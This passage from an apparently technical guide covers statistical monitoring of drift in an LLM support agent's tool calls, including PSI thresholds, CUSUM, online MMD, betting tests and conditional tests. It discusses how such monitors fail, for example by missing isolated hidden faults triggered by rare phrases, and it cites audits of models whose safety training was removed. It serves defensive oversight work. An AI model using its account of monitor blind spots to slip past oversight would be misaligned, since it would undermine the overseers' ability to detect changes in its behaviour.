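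The formula also gives the cut-off that an unchanged system exceeds only 5% of the time:

| Items in each sample | Four categories | Ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0034 |

The support agent's PSI of 0.132 is high enough to investigate under Lewis's rule, whatever the sample size. By the formula, the same value is unremarkable when each sample has 100 calls but overwhelming evidence of drift when each has 1,000.

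Karasan and Hekimoğlu checked the formula with 10,000 simulated pairs of samples. They report an average PSI of 0.018 for 10 categories and 500 items in each sample. The formula gives 0.036 for that size and 0.018 for 1,000 items, so they seem to have misstated the size. Potgieter and colleagues' simulations are a better check. The researchers treated the reference shares as known, which removes 1/m from the formula, so 50 items compared with a known reference should give the same average PSI as 100 items in each of two samples. With 50 items and 10 categories, 23.6% of samples without any change had a PSI above 0.25. This is close to the 19% from the formula, which is less accurate when each category has only a few items.

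Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a real change with a true PSI of 0.1. The measured PSI exceeded 0.25, the threshold for the rule's most serious verdict, in 55% of samples of 50 items and 0.03% of samples of 500. The verdict on a change of a given size therefore depends heavily on sample size. The low rate at 500 isn't a fault in itself, because the rule reserves that verdict for larger changes.

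Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend using a formula-based cut-off only when each sample has at least 400 items and every category has an expected count of at least five. Otherwise, they recommend permutation tests. Teams often can't meet these conditions when an agent has many rarely used tools.

### Statistical and practical significance

A test with a correct threshold can still raise an alarm over a change that doesn't matter in practice. Suppose a support agent makes a million calls in each period, and the share going to refunds rises from 5.0% to 5.1% while the share going to knowledge search falls by the same amount. The chi-squared statistic is about 10.9, with a p-value of 0.012. The test correctly detects a change, but one this small may not be worth acting on.

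A p-value mixes the size of a change with the amount of data, so a team should report the size separately, with an interval that shows how precisely it is known. For the refund share, the approximate 95% intervals are:

| Calls in each sample | Refund share | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% to 15% | 10 points | 1.8 to 18.2 points |
| 500 | 5% to 15% | 10 points | 6.3 to 13.7 points |
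| 1,000,000 | 5% to 5.1% | 0.1 points | 0.04 to 0.16 points |

If the team has decided that a change of less than 2 points doesn't matter, only the middle row shows a change that matters. The rise in the top row could be trivial or very large, and the change in the bottom row is trivial. The team has to choose both the tool and the 2-point threshold before seeing the data. With 100 calls, the interval for refunds excludes zero even though the test on all four tools gives p = 0.11. A team that looked for the tool with the largest change would often find such an interval by chance.

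MMD on embeddings has no natural unit, so an interval around it is hard to interpret. The accuracy of a classifier trained to distinguish the two samples is easier to interpret. An accuracy of 51% means the classifier can barely tell the samples apart, even if the p-value is tiny.

Potgieter and colleagues build the tolerance into the null hypothesis, which is that no category's share has moved by more than a chosen amount δ. Their statistic is Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ, multiplied by the sample size. They set the critical value using the tolerable change that would produce the largest statistic. For the support agent, with δ = 2 points and a million calls, the critical value is about 13,000. The 0.1-point shift gives a statistic of about 22, so the test raises no alarm.

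The method requires δ to be at most the smallest reference share. A tool with a 0.1% share would limit the tolerance for every tool to 0.1 percentage points, so rare tools need a separate test here too. The method also treats the reference shares as exact, which is reasonable only if the reference sample is much larger than the current window.

### Calls from the same session

All the sample sizes so far assume independent calls, which calls from the same session are not. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives the standard correction for a similar problem, in which a language model rates the same item N times:

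effective sample size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if the ratings of an item are independent and 1 if they are always the same. In the paper's tests on one benchmark, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings of an item carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

The same formula applies to ten calls from one session. With ρ = 0.3, they count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent calls, so 1,000 calls from 100 such sessions count as about 270. Longer sessions add little, because a session's effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.3 here.

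Ignoring the correlation overstates power and also causes too many false alarms. If every tool has the same correlation, the chi-squared statistic for an unchanged agent is on average 3.7 times as large as it should be, and it exceeds 7.81 about 55% of the time instead of 5%. A permutation test that shuffles single calls also gives too many false alarms.

Shuffling whole sessions corrects the false-alarm rate. If the same customers return often, the team should shuffle customers instead. Neither method recovers the information lost because the calls are correlated. To detect the rise in refunds to 15% with 80% power, each sample needs about 660 calls, in 66 sessions of ten, instead of 180 independent calls.

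A team can estimate ρ from its own log by computing the share of refund calls in each ten-call session, then the variance of these shares across sessions. If 5% of calls were refunds and calls were independent, the variance would be 0.05 × 0.95/10 = 0.00475. If the actual variance is 0.0176, it is 3.7 times as large, and solving 1 + 9ρ = 3.7 gives ρ = 0.3.

Published correlations for agents describe repeated runs of the same task, not successive calls within a session. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports values from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a set of tasks for agents. These correlations matter more for tests with fixed prompts, where a team can deal with them by running every prompt equally often on both sides and shuffling only within prompts, as AgentProv does.

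### Why no alarm doesn't prove stability

A team may want to show that an agent has stayed the same, for example after a supposedly harmless update. An ordinary test can't show this, since with 50 calls in each sample it usually misses even a tripling of refunds. If the agent has changed, collecting less data makes the test more likely to miss the change and give the team the result it wants.

Equivalence tests reverse the burden of proof. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, take as their null hypothesis that MMD(P, Q) is at least θ, a margin chosen in advance. Rejecting it supports the conclusion that the two distributions differ by less than θ. Their bootstrap version works as follows:

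1. Compute the biased MMD between the reference sample and the current window.
2. From each of the two samples, draw a new sample of the same size with replacement, and compute its MMD from the sample it came from. Add the two distances.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, and let η be the value that only 5% of the sums exceed.
4. Conclude that the distributions are equivalent if the MMD from step 1 plus η is less than θ.

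The triangle inequality implies that the true distance between P and Q is at most the distance between the two samples plus each sample's distance from its own distribution. The team can't observe these last two distances, but it can estimate how large they might be by resampling.

Suppose the support team would accept a shift of up to 3 points from knowledge search to refunds, which corresponds to θ = 0.042. With 1,000 independent calls in each sample, η is about 0.073, which exceeds θ, so no result could establish equivalence. With about 8,000 calls, an unchanged agent would pass about 80% of the time. An ordinary chi-squared test needs only about 1,400 calls to detect a 3-point shift with the same power. Part of the gap arises because the triangle inequality gives a conservative bound, which allows for both samples being off in the worst direction at once.

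Liu and Gandy also present a version based on a normal approximation. It had more power in their experiments, but when the margin was small it wrongly declared equivalence too often, even with moderately large samples. The bootstrap version controlled its error rate in simulations with normally distributed data and in a test that mixed images of the digit 3 into images of the digit 1. Liu and Gandy didn't test either version on text or agent logs. Both versions assume independent records, so a team would have to adapt the resampling to whole sessions.

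Choosing θ is the hardest part. Liu and Gandy suggest taking the smallest margin at which an unchanged system would pass with a given power, such as 80%. This is useful for planning, but it makes the margin depend on the amount of data instead of on how much change is acceptable. With 1,000 calls in each sample, the support team would get a margin of about 0.13, or a shift of 9 points, so an agent whose refunds had risen from 5% to 13% could count as equivalent.

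A team therefore needs a third verdict for when there is too little data to decide. Bhardwaj's AgentAssay can return "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail, and it reports a regression only if the change is both statistically significant and larger than a set minimum. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate with 90% power takes about 100 runs per scenario. This estimate is about right if the old rate is known to be 90%. If the team has to estimate the old rate as well, it needs about 210 runs of each version.

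### Choosing the sample size by simulation

Formulas for power assume independent records and a simple change. A simulation on old logs can use the agent's real sessions and the exact test that the team plans to run:

1. Name the smallest change that matters, such as a rise in refunds from 5% to 7%.
2. Take sessions from a period in which the agent was stable, and randomly draw two groups of equal size, without using any session twice.
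3. Run the test on the two groups, with the same kernel, shuffling and threshold as in production.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times. The share of alarms estimates the false-alarm rate, which should be close to 5%.
5. Repeat the procedure, but plant the change in one of the groups each time. For the rise to 7%, turn 4% of its knowledge searches into refund calls. The share of alarms now estimates the power.
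6. Increase the number of sessions until the power reaches a target such as 80%.

A simulation with 1,000 repetitions estimates a power of 80% to within about 2.5 percentage points. Power should rise steadily with the sample size, and a drop suggests a mistake in the simulation. Karasan and Hekimoğlu simulated a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation and report that the power of PSI rose from 32% with 200 items in each sample to 96% with 1,000. But with 1,000 items in one sample, the power fell from 94% to 88% when the other sample grew from 600 to 800, so the figures are only a rough guide.

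The result depends on how the team plants the change. Thirty extra refund calls are easier to detect when spread over thirty sessions than over three, because a test that shuffles whole sessions has less evidence when fewer sessions change. If a fault is likely to affect entire sessions, the simulation should alter entire sessions. For text, the team can replace some requests with real ones of the kind it worries about, such as complaints about a faulty product.

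Random groups from the same period also hide differences between days and weeks, so the team should run the test on pairs of weeks with no known change between them. If far more than 5% of these comparisons raise an alarm, traffic varies naturally from week to week, and the team needs to compare matching days or types of request before addressing power.

The required sample may be impractically large. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% takes about 2,900 independent calls, or 10,800 calls in sessions of ten with ρ = 0.3. At 1,000 calls a week, the current window would have to cover 11 weeks. A test on refunds alone would need about a quarter fewer calls, and a much larger reference would roughly halve the window. If that is still too slow, the team can aim to detect only larger changes, or run fixed requests through the agent and collect as many answers as it is willing to pay for.

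## Testing continuously

A threshold of 0.05 limits the false alarm rate of a single test to 5%, but a monitor keeps testing while the agent runs. If the agent hasn't changed, an hourly test gives an average of 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false alarms a day. Most teams also watch more than one channel, such as tool shares, refund amounts, answer lengths and types of request. Testing 20 independent channels once gives a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of at least one false alarm, and testing them all every hour gives an average of 24 false alarms a day.

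The same problem arises when a team keeps adding records to one window and retesting until the p-value falls below 0.05. Statisticians call this optional stopping, and Xie points out that repeated prompting and selective use of a model's outputs also cause it.

### Correcting for many channels

The Bonferroni correction for 20 channels lowers each channel's threshold to 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The support team's chi-squared test then needs about 310 independent calls in each sample, instead of 180, to detect a rise in refunds from 5% to 15% with 80% power. A permutation test needs at least 399 shuffles to reach a p-value of 0.0025.

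Bonferroni is stricter than necessary if the channels overlap. More refund requests, for example, would change the tool shares, the topics and probably the answer lengths as well. The team can allow for this by shuffling all the channels together:

1. Compute the statistic for every channel, put them on a common scale and keep the largest.
2. Shuffle whole sessions between the two samples, recompute all 20 statistics and again keep the largest.
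3. Repeat step 2 many times, and report drift if the original maximum is in the top 5%.

If all 20 channels measured the same thing, this test would be no stricter than a test on one of them.

### Run length and detection delay

For a monitor that never stops, a false-alarm rate per test is less useful than the average run length, which is the average time before the monitor raises an alarm on an unchanged agent. If the tests are independent, the average run length in tests is one divided by the significance threshold, so a threshold of 0.05 gives 20 tests. A stricter threshold lengthens the average run length, but it also lengthens the detection delay, which is the average time between a real change and the alarm.

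Suppose that the support agent makes 200 independent calls an hour. The team compares each hour with 200 fresh calls from a large reference log, and refunds jump from 5% to 15% at the start of an hour. For the chi-squared test on the four tools, the approximate results are:

| Threshold for each test | Average time between false alarms | Power of each test | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 hours | 85% | 1.2 hours |
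| 0.0014 | 30 days | 42% | 2.4 hours |
| 0.00011 | 1 year | 20% | 5 hours |

Between the top and bottom rows, false alarms become more than 400 times rarer, while the delay only quadruples. For a large change like this one, a strict threshold therefore adds little delay relative to the false alarms it prevents.

With an average run length of 30 days, 63% of unchanged agents will have had a false alarm by day 30 if every test has the same small chance of one. Reusing one reference sample for every hourly test also makes false alarms cluster. If that sample happens to contain few refund calls, the number of refund calls will look high in every later hour.

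### Window length

The best window depends on the size of the change. The next table compares hourly and daily windows for the same agent, with thresholds that give one false alarm every 30 days in both cases:

| Window | Average delay, refunds rise to 15% | Average delay, refunds rise to 7% |
|---|---|---|
| One hour (200 calls) | 2.4 hours | about 8 days |
| One day (4,800 calls) | 24 hours | 25 hours |

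The daily test would almost certainly detect the large change, but only after the day ends. The hourly test almost never has enough calls to detect the small change. A team that wants to detect both kinds of change quickly can run both tests, with a stricter threshold for each.

### Cumulative sums

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, has no fixed window. It adds up small deviations until they become too large to be plausible as chance. To detect a rise in refunds, let x be 1 for a refund call and 0 for any other call, and update the sum S after every call:

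new S = max(0, old S + x − k)

The allowance k is set at 0.10, between the old refund share of 5% and the new share of 15%. Each refund call therefore adds 0.9 to S, and any other call subtracts 0.1. After a refund, three other calls and another refund, S goes from 0 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 1.5. At a refund share of 5%, S falls by about 0.05 per call on average and keeps returning to zero. At 15%, it rises by about 0.05 per call on average until it reaches the alarm level h.

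With h = 6.4, the monitor raises a false alarm about every 144,000 calls if the agent hasn't changed, or every 30 days at 200 calls an hour. It detects a rise to 15% after an average of about 115 calls, or 35 minutes, and a rise to 7% after about 31 hours. CUSUM detects both changes much faster than the hourly window does, but the comparison favours CUSUM because here it monitors a single tool for a rise and treats the old share of 5% as known. The team would need a second sum to detect a fall, and more sums for the other tools.

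A CUSUM subtracts its allowance once per call, so the time between calls doesn't affect it. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) compared a CUSUM with a decaying sum that halves every 150 seconds, using errors from 20 recorded runs of a coding agent. With no time between actions, the decaying sum stayed above its alarm level almost constantly after first reaching it. With 60 seconds or more between actions, it never reached that level. The CUSUM gave identical alarms at every speed. Real agents' speeds vary this much, since one may call tools every second or two while another waits minutes for a person's approval.

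Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, uses CUSUM within single agent runs. A small network predicts the features of each step from the earlier steps, and the size of its error is used to update a separate sum for each of three channels: the text, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and the details of the action. An alarm is triggered when the largest of the three sums crosses a threshold. Dubey sets this threshold from the highest value that any of the sums reaches in each healthy run, which accounts for both the many steps and the three channels.

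A monitor that accumulates evidence across steps is more useful when more steps follow a fault. In 1,002 runs with planted faults, Dubey's monitor detected 9 percentage points more faults than one that scored each step on its own when at most three steps followed the fault, and 40 points more when nine or more did.

### Online MMD

A single refund indicator is easy to add up, but a change in text may not show up in any one number. An online MMD detector keeps a window of the most recent W records. When a new record arrives, the detector drops the oldest one and recomputes MMD² between the window and a fixed reference sample.

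The difficulty lies in the threshold, because successive windows share all but one record. If the first window raised no alarm, the second is unlikely to raise one either. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, show that a threshold chosen for the first window therefore gives fewer false alarms later, at an unknown rate. Their remedy is to simulate the moving window on the reference data:

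1. Choose the average run length, for example 1,000 records. The chance of a false alarm at each step should then be 1/1,000.
2. Randomly set aside 2W − 1 of the reference records as an imitation stream, and keep the rest as the reference.
3. Move a window through the imitation stream and compute MMD² at each of its W positions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Set the threshold for the first position so that one in 1,000 of the streams exceeds it. Discard those streams, set the threshold for the second position from the others, and continue in this way.

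The threshold stays the same after W positions. By then, every record in the window except the newest has been included in as many earlier tests as its position allows, so further tests without an alarm add no new kind of information.

In simulations with 1,000 reference records and a window of 25, the method's average run lengths were within about 1% of the target. Two earlier methods missed it by 15% to 25% on average. One of them ran about 30% too long for a target of 128 records and 30% too short for a target of 1,024. The better calibration did not reduce power. Cobb and colleagues also tested the method on tissue scans, with a window of 100 and a target of 5,000. Without a change, the detector ran for an average of 4,949 scans before a false alarm. When the scans started to come from a different hospital, it raised an alarm after an average of 52.8 scans, when only about half the window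 came from the new hospital.

Updating the statistic takes little computation, because each update uses only the kernel values of the arriving and departing records. Setting the thresholds takes more. Seldon's *Online Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, the guide to this detector in the Alibi Detect library, recommends at least ten times as many simulations as the average run length. For one false alarm every 144,000 calls, the support team would need at least 1.44 million simulated streams. Testing once per session of ten calls would reduce the minimum to 144,000 streams.

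### Testing by betting

CUSUM and online MMD limit how often false alarms occur, but a monitor that runs long enough will eventually raise one. A betting test instead limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets that the distribution has changed. If it hasn't, the bets are fair, so wealth should not grow on average. Wealth at any moment is an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis of no change.

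If there is no drift, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the game lasts (Ville's inequality). A test at the 5% level therefore reports drift when wealth reaches 20. The team can check the wealth after every record, stop early or continue past the planned end without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%.

Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, build such a test by pairing each new record y with a reference record x. After each pair, they multiply wealth by

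1 + λ [g(y) − g(x)]

The function g gives every record a score between −½ and ½, and the stake λ determines how much of the wealth is at risk. If P = Q, the two records are equally likely to come in either order, so gains and losses cancel on average. The tester may choose a new g and λ for each pair, but only using earlier pairs. In the MMD version, g is an estimate of the witness function, as in the martingale test, and no shuffling is needed.

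For refund calls, let g be ½ for a refund and −½ for any other call, with a stake of 0.5. If only the current call is a refund, wealth is multiplied by 1.5. If only the reference call is a refund, it halves. If both or neither are refunds, it doesn't change. The table leaves out the pairs that don't change it:

| Pair | Which call is a refund | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current | 1.50 |
| 2 | Current | 2.25 |
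| 3 | Reference | 1.13 |
| 4 | Current | 1.69 |
| 5 | Current | 2.53 |
| 6 | Current | 3.80 |
| 7 | Current | 5.70 |
| 8 | Current | 8.54 |
| 9 | Current | 12.8 |
| 10 | Current | 19.2 |
| 11 | Current | 28.8 |

At the tenth pair, wealth is just below 20. The team can collect more data because the result is so close, which would raise the false-alarm rate of an ordinary test but not of this one. The next pair triggers the alarm. If refunds have risen from 5% to 15%, wealth takes an average of about 110 pairs to reach 20, including pairs that leave it unchanged.

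Betting works less well if the change comes late. With a constant stake, wealth tends to shrink while nothing changes, and after 1,000 unchanged pairs it would typically be about a millionth. The test would then need nearly 600 pairs to detect the same rise. Lowering the stake when bets are losing reduces the loss. The team can also reset wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1, much as CUSUM keeps its sum from falling below zero. The 5% limit then no longer applies, but an alarm level of 1,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 pairs.

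E-values are also easy to combine across channels, because their average is itself an e-value, even if the channels depend on each other. With 20 channels, the team can report drift when the average wealth reaches 20. One channel could trigger this alone by reaching 400, the same level that a Bonferroni correction would require, but moderate evidence in several channels can also trigger it. Stability Monitor, the system that checks model services every few hours, uses an e-value to combine its successive rounds.

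### Dependent calls and an uncertain reference

All three methods need a model of how an unchanged agent behaves, and in their basic form they assume independent records. The CUSUM above raises an alarm after eight refund calls in a row. If calls were independent and 5% of them were refunds, such a run would almost never happen, but a single customer returning eight items could cause one. The team can avoid this kind of false alarm by treating each session as one record, both in the CUSUM and in the simulations for online MMD.

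Betting is somewhat more flexible, because a bet stays fair as long as the two records in a pair are interchangeable given everything that came before. Shekhar and Ramdas use this property to extend their test to distributions that vary over time. For an agent with a weekly cycle, a team could pair Monday sessions with earlier Monday sessions. However, each pair uses up a reference record, so a stored sample of 1,000 sessions lasts for only 1,000 pairs.

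An inaccurate reference can also make the run length much shorter than intended. With 1,000 reference calls, a sample share of 5% could easily come from a true share of 6%. The CUSUM designed for 5% would then raise a false alarm about every 5 days instead of every 30. Online MMD uses the same stored sample in its simulations and in operation, but this sample still has to represent normal traffic.

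In Dubey's test on real agent runs, the monitor's alarm threshold was set using runs of Qwen2.5 7B, and it then raised an alarm in 75% of healthy runs of Llama 3.1 8B on matching tasks. It ranked faulty runs above healthy ones hardly better than chance, with a ROC AUC of 0.53, which rose to 0.885 after recalibration on the new model. The alarms were correct as signs of drift, because the model had changed, but the monitor was useless for detecting faults until it had a new reference.

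### An audit with a tolerance

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applies betting to language models. The test sends each prompt to the original model and the current one, and a scoring program rates both answers from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network serves as g. After each batch of prompts, it retrains on all the scores so far and sets the bets for the next batch. To run the test, a team must still have access to the original model.

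The test has a tolerance ε for changes that are too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two score distributions, as measured by the best network of the permitted kind, is at most ε. Even when the null hypothesis is true, a bet can therefore multiply wealth by up to 1 + ε on average. Dividing every factor by e^ε, which is at least 1 + ε, removes this advantage. With ε = 0.0038, the division reduces wealth by a factor of about 45 over 1,000 prompts, so a change has to produce gains larger than that for wealth to grow overall.

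Richter and colleagues ran the strict version of the test, with ε = 0, on three models from 2023 and 2024 after training away their safety behaviour to different degrees. Each run used up to 2,000 prompts. The detection rate was almost 80% even for the versions of Llama-3 8B closest to the original, and detecting larger changes took only hundreds of prompts.

They then trained Llama-3 8B on five groups of unrelated tasks, such as turning data into text, which made its answers more toxic on average. They set ε to 0.0038, the distance they had measured after changing only the model's sampling settings. The test detected all five changes within 4,000 prompts in each of 24 runs. When ε was 0.076, the distance to a version trained to refuse less, the test usually raised no alarm.

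For translation, the tolerance was the amount of change that adding examples to the prompt would cause. The test distinguished Llama-3 8B from a better translation model after 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 runs. With larger models, it found no difference in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. The tolerance for the larger models was about eight times as high, because adding examples had changed the larger Llama model's translations much more.

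A suitable tolerance is hard to choose because the distance has no everyday unit. The estimated distance also kept growing as the network received more data, so it depends on how many prompts the team uses. The researchers warn that the test isn't designed to detect isolated changes, such as a hidden fault that a rare phrase triggers. To monitor several behaviours with separate tolerances, they suggest running parallel tests with a Bonferroni correction.

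They also compared their test with a KS test repeated after every 25 prompts. For unchanged models, the KS test raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models, while the betting test's rate stayed below 5% for all three. Each model had 24 runs, so 8.3% is two runs and the betting test's highest rate, 4.2%, is one. This is too little data to show how much repeated testing inflates false alarms. Using the same prompts for both models may also have made their scores more alike than independent samples would be, making the KS test less likely to raise an alarm.

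### SHIFT-JEV: several detectors on one stream

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, monitor models that choose from a list of options, for example to send a customer's message to the right department. This is close to tool choice, although the models make single decisions and don't carry out tasks. The monitor combines three kinds of detector:

- CUSUM on signals from each decision, such as the model's confidence or the distance of the input's embedding from past inputs
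- a KS test on a moving window of estimated error risks
- a chi-squared test that compares the options chosen in the last 50 decisions with their past frequencies

The researchers used simulated streams to set each alarm level so that at most 5% of unchanged streams would raise an alarm. Each test stream had 200 ordinary items followed by 200 in which some or all items came from a changed source. The table shows the detection rates for Qwen3-4B when all of the last 200 items were changed, with the average delay in items in parentheses. The last column gives the false-alarm rate on fresh unchanged streams:

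| Detector | New subject area | Requests that fit no option | Different mix of answers | Altered list of options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on embedding distance | 98% (11) | 98% (6) | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| KS test on error risk | 99% (16) | 96% (10) | 0% | 33% (127) | 7% |
| Chi-squared test on chosen options | 94% (10) | 98% (10) | 99% (36) | 64% (89) | 10% |

Only the chi-squared test detected a change in the mix of correct answers. It detected 86% of these shifts even when only half of the later items came from the changed source. Each input still looked ordinary and the model was as confident as before, so signals from single decisions didn't change. For the support agent, this suggests that counting tool calls can reveal a change that embeddings and confidence scores miss.

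Saeed and colleagues ran six detectors on each of two models. The 12 false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 10%, and five exceeded the 5% target. The researchers conclude that their simulations were somewhat optimistic.

The researchers suggest that CUSUM on embedding distance and the chi-squared test together cover all four kinds of change. Running both brings back the multiple-channel problem, since their combined false-alarm rate for this model could be as high as 15%. The 5% limit also applies to one stream, not to a month of operation. If unchanged streams were 400 items long, like the test streams, an agent making 200 decisions an hour would complete 12 a day, and each detector would average about 0.6 false alarms a day.

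## From an alarm to its cause and consequences

An alarm from a single comparison or a continuous monitor means only that two samples differ by more than chance would explain. The support team still has to find out what changed and whether the change does harm.

### The requests or the agent

As shown earlier, a rise in refund requests from 20% to 60% of traffic is enough to lift the refund share from 5% to 15% while the agent stays the same. A change in the agent can also leave no trace in the shares. Suppose refund requests fall to 10% of traffic, and the agent now calls the refund tool for 50% of them instead of 25%. If the extra refund calls replace knowledge searches, all the tool shares stay the same:

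| | Reference | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that come from refund requests | 20% | 10% |
| Refund tool, given a refund request | 25% | 50% |
| Knowledge search, given a refund request | 30% | 5% |
| Knowledge search, given another request | 55% | 55% |
| Refund share overall | 5% | 5% |
| Knowledge search share overall | 50% | 50% |

MMD² on the tool names is 0, so a test on all calls together can't detect the change, however many calls it uses. A test on refund requests alone detects it easily. In a sample of 1,000 independent calls from each period, the agent made 50 refund calls out of 200 calls on refund requests in the first period, and 50 out of 100 in the second. The p-value for this rise from 25% to 50% is about 0.00002.

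Testing pairs of request type and tool doesn't solve the problem, because in logged traffic the pairs also change when the mix of requests does. If refund requests rise to 60% and the agent stays the same, MMD² on the pairs is 0.109, more than five times its value on the tool names alone. Wang and colleagues can use such pairs in AgentProv because they send every task equally often to both models. *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing* (2022) makes the general point that two periods can have the same responses to each input but different joint distributions, so a difference between the joint distributions doesn't show that the responses to each input have changed.

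The team needs to test the null hypothesis that P(tool | request) is the same in both periods for every request, while P(request) may differ. *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) calls this the hypothesis of covariate shift.

### Testing tool choice given the request

#### Strata

The simplest method is to sort requests into types, called strata, and compare tool choices within each type. This is context-matched testing with only a few contexts. In the example above, MMD² among refund requests is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. Refund requests make up 10% of current calls and nothing changed in the rest, so the weighted average is 0.0125 instead of 0.

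If strata are too broad, a change in the mix of requests within a stratum can still look like a change in the agent. Suppose the agent calls the refund tool for 40% of refund requests about damaged goods and 10% of those from customers who changed their minds. If the two kinds of request are equally common, the overall rate is 25%. If damaged goods grow to 80% of refund requests, the rate rises to 34% even though the agent hasn't changed. Narrower strata avoid this, but each contains fewer requests, which reduces the test's power.

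#### Reweighting

Reweighting adjusts the reference sample to the current mix of requests. Each reference record gets the weight

weight = current share of its request type / reference share of its request type

If refund requests rise from 20% to 60%, each old refund request gets a weight of 3 and every other old request a weight of 0.5. The reweighted refund share is 3 × 5% = 15%, which matches the current share, so the change in users explains the whole rise. If refund requests instead fall to 10%, their weight is 0.5 and the reweighted share is 2.5%. The observed share is 5%, twice what the old agent would have produced with these requests.

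For free text, a classifier can estimate the weights. The team trains it to distinguish reference requests from current ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a request a 75% chance of being current, that request's weight is 0.75/0.25, or 3.

Uneven weights reduce the information in the sample. With weights of 3 for a fifth of the records and 0.5 for the rest, 1,000 reference calls provide only about as much information as 500 equally weighted ones. *Covariate Shift Corrected Conditional Randomization Test* (2024) uses similar weights in a chi-squared test for a related problem, checking whether two variables are associated in one population using data from another. The weights bring the test's false-alarm rate, which would otherwise be too high, to the correct level in large samples.

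When both the requests and the agent change, the team may want to know how much each contributed. Suppose refund requests rise from 20% to 40% and the agent's refund rate on them rises from 25% to 37.5%, which again gives a refund share of 15%, up from 5%. At the old refund rate, the extra requests account for 5 of the 10 points. At the new rate, they account for 7.5. Both calculations are correct. They differ because 2.5 points of the rise occur only when both changes happen together. A report should therefore give both figures or state which refund rate it uses.

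#### Conditional tests

A conditional test works with detailed requests without sorting them into types. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) labels each record with its period and tests whether the tool still depends on the period once the request is known. This turns the problem into a test of conditional independence, for which many methods exist. According to the earlier *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures*, this conversion isn't valid in general. *General Frameworks* aims to justify it rigorously.

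*De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024) also measures the size of the change. Its statistic, reported with a confidence interval, corresponds to the average total variation distance between the old and new responses to the same input. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of outcomes under two distributions. For the refund requests in the table above, it is 0.25 because 25% of the agent's choices moved from knowledge search to refunds.

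Like the context-aware test, all these methods can compare only the kinds of request that occur in both periods.

### Finding the records behind an alarm

For tool names, the terms of MMD² show which tools contributed to an alarm, such as refunds and knowledge search in the running example. They don't show which change caused the other. The tools' shares of calls add up to 100%, so a larger share for refunds must lower some other share, even if the agent searches as often as before.

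The witness function can rank text records by how much more similar they are, on average, to the current window than to the reference sample, so a reviewer can start with the highest values. *Two-sample Statistics Based on Anisotropic Kernels* (2017) recommends the function for interpreting test results but notes that it doesn't estimate the difference between the two probability densities. As with MMD itself, too large a bandwidth can hide a small group of new requests.

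Suppose 50 of 1,000 current requests complain about the same faulty kettle in nearly identical words, and nothing like them appears in the reference. If their similarity to one another is close to 1 and their similarity to everything else is close to 0, each has a witness value of about 50/1,000, or 0.05. A single message that resembles nothing else has a value of only 1/1,000, which comes from its similarity to itself. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) describes this as sensitivity to coherent departures rather than to isolated improbable events. A team that wants to find single strange requests needs a different method.

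According to the same paper, when only a fraction ε of the current window comes from a new source, MMD² shrinks to ε² of its value for a complete change, while the witness function shrinks only to ε of its value. With 5% new requests, MMD² is 0.25% of its full value and the witness function is 5%. Apart from chance variation, the ranking of the records doesn't depend on ε.

The witness function ranks records even when nothing has changed, because two samples always differ a little. A plausible explanation of the ten top-ranked requests therefore does not confirm the alarm. To check it, the team can use the method in *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (2021), which estimates the witness function from one half of the data and tests on the other half whether the function's average differs between the two periods. The test is an ordinary comparison of two means. The paper also argues that learning the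 witness function directly is better than learning a kernel.

If the records have named features, such as message length, hour and refund amount, the kernel can weight each one separately. *Variable Selection in Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Interpretable Distribution Comparison* (2023) adjusts these weights to maximize the test's power and uses them to select the features that differ. Feature selection is less helpful for embeddings, because a single coordinate rarely has a clear meaning.

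### Replaying old requests

A team can also send old requests to the current agent. Fixed prompts isolate the model in the same way, but replayed requests come from real traffic and keep its original mix. If the old version is still available, the team can run both versions on both sets of requests. In the example where the refund share stayed at 5%, the results would be:

| | Old requests | Current requests |
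|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 5% | 2.5% |
| Current agent | 10% | 5% |

The log contains only the two 5% figures on the diagonal. Comparing them with the other two shows that the current agent makes twice as many refund calls as the old one on either set of requests. Reweighting estimates the 2.5% figure without running the old agent, but it relies on the right request types or a good classifier.

As with fixed prompts, a single run isn't enough to judge a request, so the team should run each request more than once or compare totals over many requests.

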